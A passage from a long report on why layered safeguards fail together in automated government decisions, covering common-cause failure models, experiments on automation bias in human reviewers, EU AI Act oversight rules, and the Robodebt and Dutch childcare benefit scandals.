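*P* ≈ [(1 − β)*q*]<sup>*k*</sup> + β*q*

Two alarms that each fail in one emergency out of 100 would both fail in one out of 10,000 if they were independent. With a β of 10%, the formula gives 0.009<sup>2</sup> + 0.001, or about 11 in 10,000, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from the shared part. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on safety at the Large Hadron Collider particle accelerator, makes the same general point that when two protective barriers are each reliable, even a small common cause can dominate the risk that both fail.

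In the invented agency, if each safeguard faced all 20,000 errors, it would miss 3,800 of them, or 19%. Of those, 2,000 have the shared cause, so β is 2,000 / 3,800, or 53%, not the 10% of errors that all the safeguards miss. The formula then gives 2,015 remaining errors, close to the exact 2,018. If each safeguard caught 99% of ordinary errors, it would miss only 2,180 of the 20,000, and β would rise to 92%. A high β can therefore mean that the safeguards catch other errors well. The product β*q* is a better guide to the remaining risk, and it would still be 10%.

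Engineers who lack records of joint failures often estimate β with a checklist. The one in IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems, has 37 questions on topics such as physical separation, differences in design, and staff training. The answers give a β of 0.5% to 5% for units that process signals, and 1% to 10% for sensors and devices that act on the signals, such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report that critics find many of the questions ambiguous and the scores somewhat arbitrary. An engineer can also fix one or two weaknesses without changing the result. These ranges are for equipment, so an agency has no good reason to apply them to reviewers and appeals officers who read the same file.

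The beta-factor model also assumes that every common cause disables all the components. But a false tax record may mislead the data check and the reviewer without misleading the claimant, who knows what she earned and can bring her payslips to an appeal. The alpha-factor model allows for this by estimating separately how often failure events involve one, two or three components. The estimate for *k* components is the number of failure events that involved exactly *k* of them, divided by the total number of failure events in the group.

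American nuclear regulators use the alpha-factor model, and their records show that common-cause failures can become much rarer. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 164 such failures at commercial nuclear plants in 1997–2001 and 13 in 2017–2020, a fall from about 33 a year to about three. This decline also leaves analysts with less data for estimating the remaining risk. A benefits agency with no common-cause failures on record is in a weaker position than the nuclear industry, because it may have had some without noticing them.

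Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a common-cause failure from the coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several components to that cause. In the invented agency, the root cause is the tax authority's wrong entry, and the coupling factor is that all three safeguards rely on it. The agency can help prevent such failures by addressing either one, for example by getting entries corrected or by giving the appeals officer other evidence. Some coupling factors, such as shared training, procedures or budgets, do not appear on any diagram of the software. Dung and Mai's list of general failure modes begins with an unwillingness or inability to pay the cost of safety. A spending cut could weaken the invented agency's data check, reviewers and appeals office in the same year.

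### Programs written separately that failed together

Some designers of critical software have tried to make failures independent by having separate teams write the same program, then running the versions side by side and taking a majority vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether versions written this way fail independently.

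Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million random cases. The programs were individually very reliable, with 23 of them right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight versions failed at once. Some of the students had made the same mistakes in geometry, such as overlooking one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than calculations that assume independence predict, not that they are useless.

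*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. Of the programs produced using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake, computing the wrong circle around three points, appeared in all three languages.

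Ron and colleagues then tried every group of three programs, 17,296 in all, with a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed. The gain is real, although one program with 10,469 failures inflates the single-program average, and the other 47 averaged about 173. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419. Voting removed most of the mistakes that only one program in a group made, but left those that at least two shared.

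### How an extra safeguard can add risk

In the calculations so far, an extra safeguard may do little good but never does harm. Political scientist Scott Sagan challenged that assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), written when American officials wanted more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He described three ways more guards could reduce security. An added guard can cause a failure that defeats the other guards too, for instance by helping thieves from the inside. Guards may shirk because they expect others to stay alert. Managers may take greater risks because they feel protected.

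Shirking can cancel the benefit of extra layers. Suppose the invented agency has a single reviewer who knows that nobody else will look at the file, and he catches 90% of the 20,000 errors, leaving 2,000. If the agency instead appoints three reviewers, and each relies on the other two and catches only half, 0.5<sup>3</sup> of the errors remain, or 2,500, even if the reviewers miss errors independently. The three reviewers leave more errors than the single reviewer if each catches less than about 54%.

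The layered calculation also leaves out the harm from false alarms. The hypothetical agency makes 980,000 correct decisions a year, so a fourth automatic check that wrongly suspends 1% of them would interrupt 9,800 valid decisions. If that check relies on the same tax records as the others, it would catch only 16 more errors. The agency would do better without the check unless it could reverse the wrongful suspensions before anyone missed a payment.

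Overcompensation increases the number of errors that reach the safeguards. If the invented agency stops interviewing new claimants because it has three checks, and its initial errors double to 40,000, the same safeguards leave 4,036 errors instead of 2,018.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that people, unlike duplicate machine parts, affect each other's performance. He added that the problem arises in almost any system where managers decide how many people to assign to a safety task. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system as its managers added guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common failure. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it occurs in real institutions.

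Safeguards can also move harm somewhere less visible. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that organisations adapt to AI rules in ways that shift harm instead of removing it, though his white paper offers no data. For example, if the invented agency had to send every refusal to a human reviewer, its managers might program the software to ask for more documents instead, and let claims lapse when people could not supply them. Recorded refusals would fall, but just as many people would go without money.

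### Accidents in which every part works

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a broader reason to expect failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), published after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling, as Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) recount in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways the operators cannot foresee or understand at the time. Tight coupling means that the links between parts are so direct and fast that there is little time or slack to work out what is happening and stop a failure from spreading.

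The two properties also require conflicting kinds of management. Central control helps everyone coordinate, but the people on site need freedom to respond quickly to something unexpected. Perrow thought an organisation could not fully have both.

Nancy Leveson, who helped run the 1986 experiment, went on to study accidents in which no component fails. The invented agency could have such an accident. Its data check triggers a letter to every claimant whose recorded income has changed. A printing firm has ten days under its contract to post the letters. The agency's software closes any claim if the claimant has not replied within 14 days of the date on the letter. The firm usually posts letters the next day, so nobody notices a problem. Then the tax authority updates 60,000 records at once, and the firm uses its full ten days. Many claimants open their letters with a day or two left, and the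 software closes thousands of valid claims.

The data check, the printing firm and the closing rule all worked as specified. A reviewer who opens one of the files will find a letter, a deadline and no reply, and will probably approve the closure. The agency may not count these cases among its 20,000 errors. A reminder letter, an obvious extra safeguard, would go into the same printing queue and lengthen it.

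*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026; AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy) describes a case in American healthcare. A model selected patients for extra care by using their healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because of inequalities in the health system, far less had been spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Predicting costs more accurately would not have corrected this. The developers had been concerned about bias but had not seen that their choice of measure would hide it.

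Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance models the whole organisation as a set of controllers, each of which acts on something and needs feedback about the result. In the invented accident, the closing rule acts on claims without feedback about when letters arrive. Analysts look for states that could lead to harm and redesign the system to avoid them. Unlike the layered calculation, the method does not multiply failure probabilities, because Leveson considers the probabilities of such accidents unknowable.

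The theories lead to different advice about adding controls. Perrow expected each new control to add complexity, and with it new ways to fail. Kroll and colleagues follow Leveson, who held that a control can help if its designers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. Removing the hazard is better still, since it can reduce both risk and complexity. For example, the agency could start the 14-day period when the letter is delivered, or stop closing claims automatically.

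### Organisations that have few accidents

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues doubted that complex and tightly coupled systems must fail. They studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid, where a mistake could kill many people but serious accidents were rare. Later researchers in this tradition, known as the high-reliability school, summarised what such organisations do in five habits, which Dietterich (2018) reviews in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*:

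- They study every mistake and near miss, and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough.
- They bring in people with different expertise to challenge the first explanation of a problem.
- A few people always know in detail what the system is doing.
- Teams practise improvising together so that they can handle surprises.
- Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations.

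These habits are also an answer to the conflict Perrow described between central control and local freedom. The organisation sets its goals and safety culture centrally, through training and shared norms, and lets people on the spot make decisions.

The cases show that an organisation can run dangerous technology for long periods with few accidents. They do not prove that the risk is zero, or show how many organisations could do the same, because the researchers chose them for their success. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two schools by taking time into account. An accident that is certain to happen eventually may not matter in practice if the expected wait is much longer than the life of the system.

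A risk that is small for one institution can be large for a country with many of them. If an agency's software has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, the chance of at least one disaster over 20 years is about 2%. Across 100 such agencies with independent risks, that chance rises to about 86%.

Reliability can also decline without anyone deciding to lower it. Staff gradually depart from written procedures to save time, and when nothing bad happens, the shortcuts become normal. Then an emergency requires close coordination, and staff can no longer manage it. High-reliability organisations resist this drift but are not immune to it.

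Most offices that use automated decision-making lack some of the conditions that helped the organisations in these studies. A crew on an aircraft carrier knows at once when a landing goes wrong, and its members' lives are at stake. If a wrongly refused claimant never appeals, the agency does not learn of the error and the claimant bears the loss. The people who understand the model best often work for a supplier, and a clerk who notices something odd may have no authority to halt anything. Benefits agencies do often have more time than a deck crew, which may have seconds to react, because they can keep paying people while they check a doubtful decision.

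Dietterich's example of facial recognition shows that whether people can use an AI system reliably depends on the setting. Across 15 deployments at public events, police in South Wales found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and received 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of all alarms were false. Dietterich could imagine a police force handling this reliably if staff checked every alarm and looked for patterns in the mistakes, but not an officer working alone, with the same software in a body camera, while confronting someone who might be armed. He concluded that institutions should not use AI where the people around it cannot achieve high reliability.

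### Disasters that somebody saw coming

Kroll and colleagues argue that the hazards behind disasters were usually well known beforehand, and that organisations failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned that launching in cold weather raised the risk of failure. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

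In both cases, another test would have added little, because the organisation already had the information and did not change its decision. For the same reason, Kroll and colleagues doubt that audits, benchmarks or documentation make anyone safer if managers can ignore the results. They want internal critics to have protection and real influence, and managers to agree in advance which findings will stop a launch.

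These cases are strong evidence against calling the accidents inevitable, but they do not establish that most disasters are foreseeable. Kroll and colleagues chose well-known disasters and did not count how many had clear warnings. They also give no figure for warnings about dangers that never materialised, which managers would have had to tell apart from the ones that mattered. Their point that designers would probably have redesigned the system if they had foreseen a failure supports Perrow. The two positions are compatible if the people who saw the danger could not act on it. Kroll and colleagues also insist that institutions can reduce risk but never "solve" it completely.

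### Three claims about inevitability

Someone who calls accidents inevitable may mean that no institution can bring its total risk to zero, that nobody could have prevented a particular accident, or that further safeguards are useless. Only the first follows from the theory and the evidence.

Total risk stays above zero because every safeguard misses something, a million decisions a year give rare failures many chances to occur, and nobody can list every way the parts may interact. An institution can still eliminate a particular hazard. If the invented agency's software cannot close claims, only clerks can close one wrongly. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent and overlapping defences for general-purpose AI but describes them as unlikely to be enough on their own.

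A given accident may have been avoidable even when some accidents are practically certain. In the most favourable calculation, 20 errors are expected to get through the hypothetical agency's safeguards each year, so at least one almost certainly will, yet each safeguard had a 90% chance of catching any one of those errors. A claimant who loses her income because of a false tax record has an even stronger complaint, since her payslips would have exposed the mistake if anyone had asked for them. If the agency tells her that some errors are inevitable, that is true of its annual total but does not explain why it got her case wrong.

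Further safeguards can still help. The invented agency's three safeguards remove about 90% of its errors even though all three miss some of the same ones. Voting among AI-written programs reduced failures, although the programs still did not fail independently, and American nuclear plants recorded far fewer common-cause failures than they had 20 years earlier. How much a further measure helps depends on which errors it prevents or catches. If the agency and the tax authority corrected nine out of ten of the false records behind the 2,000 shared errors, the annual total would fall from 2,018 to 218 without another layer of checking.

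## Testing whether human reviewers catch wrong decisions

The calculations above assumed that the invented agency's reviewer catches 90% of ordinary errors. A real agency would have to measure how many its own reviewers catch, and the evidence suggests the rate could be much lower.

A reviewer's job is to catch the software's mistakes and to take account of circumstances it ignores, such as a claimant missing a deadline because she was in hospital. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, interferes with both. For example, a reviewer may approve a refusal even though a payslip in the file proves that the claimant qualifies, or overlook an underpayment because the software raised no alert. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it came from a machine.

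### What Article 14 requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as the invented agency's eligibility model, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret and override its output, and halt it with a stop button or similar means. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law may waive this second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

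Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether awareness is enough and whether the duty falls on the right organisation. The bias arises where people use the system. The provider can put a warning on the invented agency's screens, for example, but the agency decides whether a reviewer gets ten minutes or one minute for each file. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, but the awareness duty applies only to providers.

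Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. Proving that automation bias distorted a decision requires knowing what the right decision was, and often nobody knows that. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

### Green's two objections

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

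Green first objects that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each one without reading it. Reviewers with real discretion don't reliably improve decisions either. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode software that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, which raised detention rates. They were also often harsher on black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London, by contrast, trusted live facial recognition too much and judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

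None of the seven stricter policies defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green found three common elements: reviewers should understand the software, weigh all the relevant information, and have the power to disagree. Most officials in high-stakes settings already have that power. Explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong, and in one experiment a more transparent model made people worse at spotting its errors. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In a more encouraging case that Green mentions, staff at a child welfare office in Allegheny County in the United States overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

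The second objection is that promising human review makes faulty software look acceptable and shifts the blame to junior staff. Detroit police arrested a black man based on a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

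The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similar approach in *State v. Loomis*. It allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

The first objection has more evidence behind it than the second. The 41 documents show what policymakers wrote, but not how often an agency adopted bad software because a review clause reassured it. Green would still allow human review, but agencies would have to publish evidence that their form of review works and win public approval before they use the software.

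### Three experiments on reviewers

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory model. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre first had 528 people add up numbers against the clock and decide how much borrowed money to return. Then 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how many sums the person they hired got right, or on how much their borrower repaid.

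Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received advice from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became discrimination against women with the generic model, which also shifted choices against Italians.

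Yet the professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion. The professionals ignored the models too often to benefit from their accuracy, but the generic model's slight influence was still enough to bias their decisions. Judging strangers on their arithmetic for a few euros is very different from real hiring, so the size of these effects may not be the same there.

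The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised trial with 2,784 participants as evidence that people correct AI less when correcting takes effort. In that trial, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), online workers in the United States checked emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables with suggested figures, which the researchers had prepared with deliberate errors and presented as the output of an AI system. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

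How many errors people caught depended heavily on the kind of error. The last column gives a rough equivalent for the invented agency.

| Planted error | Share caught | Equivalent in the invented agency |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped figure | 82% | Misread amount on a payslip |
| Real figure from the wrong year or category | 77% | Last year's income |
| Figure that breaks the task's definitions | 31% | Income that the benefit rules exclude |

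Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others and missed more errors, as the Safety Report describes. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66%). A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct suggestions.

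The third experiment, in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), compared 236 West Point cadets, who are training to be US Army officers, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

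In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The denominators include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it and the public had an 18.2% chance, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task. Both groups failed to take up correct advice about equally often, cadets in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. Some participants who did so may simply have trusted their own first answer.

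Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' advantage. Their analysis gives little support to the explanation about AI, because knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice after they controlled for group. The public had also taken the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Still, the result is a warning that training reviewers to be less gullible may do nothing to make them accept good advice.

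### Experts doing their own work

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined why studies of automation bias disagree. Many of the studies that found the bias had paid online workers, who want to finish quickly, to judge matters they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies that gave experts a task from their own jobs found much weaker evidence of the bias. Four studies found none, and all four had tested experts on familiar work.

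This finding is encouraging for an agency with experienced caseworkers, but it comes from seven studies that also differed in other ways. The London police officers in Green's review were also doing their own jobs, and they greatly overestimated the software's accuracy.

How well reviewers catch wrong decisions also depends on the kind of question they are asked. Most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict something, which is harder than checking a fact. The invented agency's reviewers would probably do better at checking whether a claimant's income was below the limit last month than at judging whether she is likely to commit fraud.

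### How many reviewers a million files need

If each of the invented agency's reviewers works 1,600 hours a year, the time allowed for each file determines how many it must employ:

| Time per file | Full-time reviewers | Files per reviewer a year | Wrong decisions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 104 | 9,600 | 192 |
| 1 minute | 10 | 96,000 | 1,920 |

An agency that budgets for ten reviewers has therefore already decided that each file gets about a minute, whatever its policy says about careful review. (An AI agent that makes a payment within seconds leaves no time for prior review at all.)

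When two decisions in 100 are wrong, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each file sees about one wrong decision in a working day. A reviewer who approved every file without reading it would still be right 98% of the time, so accuracy rates are almost useless for judging whether reviewers are doing their job.

The rarity of errors also makes false corrections expensive. Suppose the invented agency's reviewers catch 80% of the 20,000 wrong decisions and wrongly overturn just 2% of the 980,000 correct ones. They fix 16,000 errors and create 19,600, so the total rises from 20,000 to 23,600. In general, if reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors and wrongly overturn a share *f* of the correct decisions, review reduces the total only if

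980,000*f* < 20,000*c*, or *f* < *c*/49

For a catch rate of 80%, *f* must be below about 1.6%. The agency should also count the two kinds of error separately, because a person who wrongly loses her benefit usually suffers more than the agency does when it pays someone who does not qualify.

Some official guidance makes this problem worse. Green notes that European and British data protection bodies warn that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. But a perfect reviewer in the invented agency would agree with the software 98% of the time. If managers set a target of overturning 10% of decisions to prove that review was real, reviewers would have to overturn at least 80,000 correct ones.

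### How to test reviewers

The most direct test is to plant errors, as in the earlier test of all three safeguards together. The invented agency can take closed claims whose correct result its senior staff have established, put a mistake in each, and mix them with live files so that reviewers cannot tell them apart. It must remove the planted claims before anyone receives a letter. This test also avoids the difficulty that Laux and Ruschemeier describe, because the agency knows the right answer in advance. The mistakes should include every kind in the table of planted errors above, as well as false tax records.

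Planted errors should stay rare. More than half of the scored suggestions in the trial by Beck and colleagues were wrong, and someone who sees an error in every second file will probably be more alert than someone who sees one in 50. Suppose the agency adds 400 planted errors to 40,000 live files, which raises the error rate from 2% to about 3%. At ten minutes a file, 104 reviewers would need about two weeks to check them all, and nearly all of that is work they would have done anyway. If they catch 320 of the 400, their catch rate is 80%, give or take about four percentage points. This estimate applies to the office as a whole and can't be used to rank individuals, because each reviewer will have seen only about four planted errors.

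To find the rate of false corrections, senior staff re-examine every live decision that the reviewers overturned. They should not know which answer came from the software and which from the reviewer, because knowing may bias their judgment.

The agency can vary the workload by randomly assigning reviewers different amounts of time per file. More time may not always help. Beck and colleagues found no simple correlation between time spent and accuracy, although slower workers did somewhat better after adjusting for other differences. Suppose the agency finds that reviewers catch 80% of errors when given ten minutes per file and 30% when given one. Moving from ten reviewers to 104 would then fix 10,000 more errors a year, or about 106 for each extra reviewer, before counting false corrections. Managers can compare that figure with a reviewer's salary.

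The agency could also keep ten reviewers and have them spend ten minutes on each of about 100,000 selected files. At the same catch rates, this would fix more errors than spending a minute on every file only if more than 7.5% of the selected files were wrong. In a random selection, only 2% would be wrong, so the agency would need a good way to pick out doubtful cases.

Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the software's. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants assessed 20 tissue slides alone and then again with AI advice. The researchers counted how often participants changed a correct assessment to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. The invented agency should also count how often reviewers corrected their own mistakes after seeing the advice,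 since otherwise it would measure only the harm the advice does.

Reviewers can assess a claim before they see the software's recommendation. Green lists this among the few measures that can improve how people use algorithms, and Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation first. But assessing the whole claim takes up most of the time the software was meant to save, so an agency might require this order only for decisions that could leave someone with no income, and for a random sample of the rest.

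Catching errors doesn't help if reviewers cannot act on what they find. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval to override a decision, but neither to accept it. The trial by Beck and colleagues suggests that this extra work will discourage both good and bad overrides. The agency could instead ask for a short reason in either case and test whether that changes the catch rate. It should also track some of the planted errors that reviewers caught, to see whether the corrected decision would have reached the claimant or a manager reversed it.

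Pressure from employers can be less formal. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Centre's summary of the research, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance. Planting errors makes this easy, because the agency can then show reviewers exactly which ones they missed.

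The agency has to repeat the tests whenever the software changes, even if the change makes it more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If a better model cut the invented agency's errors from 20,000 to 10,000, but reviewers relaxed and caught 50% of them instead of 80%, they would miss 5,000 errors instead of 4,000.

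### Signing what the software has prepared

All these tests assume that the reviewer sees the evidence. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that officials can keep the right to sign decisions and still lose control of what they sign, because someone or something else selects the documents and writes the draft.

Niu's closest historical parallel comes from Ming China. The Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister in 1380 to take all executive power himself, but no emperor could handle that much paperwork alone. A secretariat began attaching a proposed reply to each document, which the emperor could approve in red ink. Approving a draft took a stroke of the brush, while rejecting one meant working out the answer himself and writing a new reply, so in practice the drafts became the decisions. According to Niu, an official today has a further reason to approve. If he overrides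 the software and is wrong, he takes the blame alone, but if he follows it, he can blame the system.

Niu also looked for signs of this in data from ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024. As a country's online public services became more developed, it was less likely to have a publicly recorded AI failure in a given year. The evidence is weak because the main estimate misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and a second analysis that meets it covers only six countries. Niu accepts that fewer recorded failures could also mean that these governments are safer. The argument about drafts does not depend on this result, since it is based on how much easier it is to approve a draft than to check it.

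Suppose the invented agency's language model summarises a file for the reviewer and leaves out a letter from a former employer. The reviewer approves the refusal because it agrees with the summary. A test with complete files would not reveal this problem, so the agency should also test reviewers with deliberate omissions. It can leave a decisive document out of the summary, keep it in the original file, and count how many reviewers open the original.

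Niu proposes that software should list, for each case, the records it found but left out, with a standard reason for each. Auditors could then discover, for example, that the software nearly always leaves out handwritten letters. Niu would also require officials to inspect the evidence or record their reasons before they approve a high-stakes decision, and would show them a written case against the draft. These steps slow the work down, and Niu doubts that organisations under competitive pressure will take them unless regulation or public purchasing rules require it.

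## Correcting wrong decisions through appeals and audits

Some wrong decisions get past even careful reviewers. Institutions then rely on appeals, audits and complaints to an ombudsman (an independent official who investigates public bodies). Most of these safeguards handle one case at a time, which works for an isolated error such as a mistyped date of birth. Software faults are harder to correct this way because they keep producing the same wrong decision until somebody changes the program, the data or the rule behind it.

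### One fault and 15,000 people

Suppose a fault wrongs 1% of the hypothetical benefits agency's claimants, and the agency finds it after 18 months. By then the agency has decided 1.5 million claims. If each person made one claim, the fault has harmed 15,000 people. If 5% of them appeal and win, and the agency settles each case individually, it corrects 750 decisions. Although the agency has conceded the same mistake in all 750 cases, the other 14,250 people get nothing.

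The appeals office could easily miss the pattern. The fault leads to about 42 appeals a month. That is roughly four for each of the ten appeals officers, who also have other cases to decide. An officer who finds a wrong income record corrects the decision and closes the file. Unless someone compares the officers' files, each officer will probably take the errors for occasional slips.

Real faults have lasted much longer than 18 months. Services Australia, which pays the country's welfare benefits, unlawfully divided people's wages between payment fortnights from about 2003 to December 2020, according to Austaxpolicy's *Ombudsman releases second investigation report*.

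### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2020, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used software to claim back welfare payments. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

The scheme relied on income averaging. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only a total for the year. The software divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight. For example, a woman earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her total is A$20,800, so the software assigns A$800 to every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing. It treats the A$10,400 assigned to those fortnights as unreported income and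 calculates a debt.

Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, which people who move on and off benefits seldom have. The official inquiry called the method "patently unreliable" in its preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations, many of which concern safeguards that already existed while the scheme was running.

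Before Robodebt, officials examined mismatches with tax records by hand and could ask an employer for payslips before claiming any money from a recipient. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier, and the software used their average income if they could not. Frontline staff were well placed to see what was going wrong, and the Royal Commission recommended that managers consult them on new programmes and respond to what they report.

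Legal advice also failed to stop the scheme. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit social security law, but the proposal ministers approved the next year left the warning out. In 2018 an outside law firm concluded that the method was unlawful, and officials never had its draft advice finalised. The New Daily (2023) reports evidence to the inquiry that bureaucrats had ignored serious questions about legality. The Royal Commission wanted such legal advice attached to any new proposal, and wanted officials to have draft advice finalised within three months or record why they had not.

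Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and from 2017 some of its members cancelled debts on the ground that an average did not prove that anyone owed money. The agency accepted each result for the person concerned but kept using averages for everyone else. It did not appeal, so no higher ruling settled the question. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, other recipients could not cite them. The Royal Commission recommended publishing such rulings and bringing the important ones to senior officials' attention.

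The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but concentrated on how the agency was running the scheme, including its letters and telephone lines, and did not settle whether the scheme was legal. The Ombudsman also depended on the departments for information. The Royal Commission later proposed a legal duty for departments to help the Ombudsman and a stronger power for the Ombudsman to obtain information.

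According to The New Daily, the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020. In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund all repayments of debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and the agency reduced the outstanding debts to zero. These measures reached people who had never appealed, about three years after the tribunal began cancelling individual debts.

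### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents pay for childcare themselves and receive a benefit from the tax office towards the cost. In the early 2010s, politicians pressed for efficiency and action against fraud. The tax office then wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far more than their mistakes justified. *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, by Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe, calls the political focus on efficiency and fraud instrumental in this outcome.

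Some parents came under suspicion through risk selection. From 2013 a statistical model scored applications for the risk of error or fraud. For part of that time it took into account whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority later found to be discriminatory. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores, but the model's output did not show why a score was high. Other parents came under suspicion without any risk score, when a fraud team investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped the benefits of all their clients, including those against whom it had no evidence.

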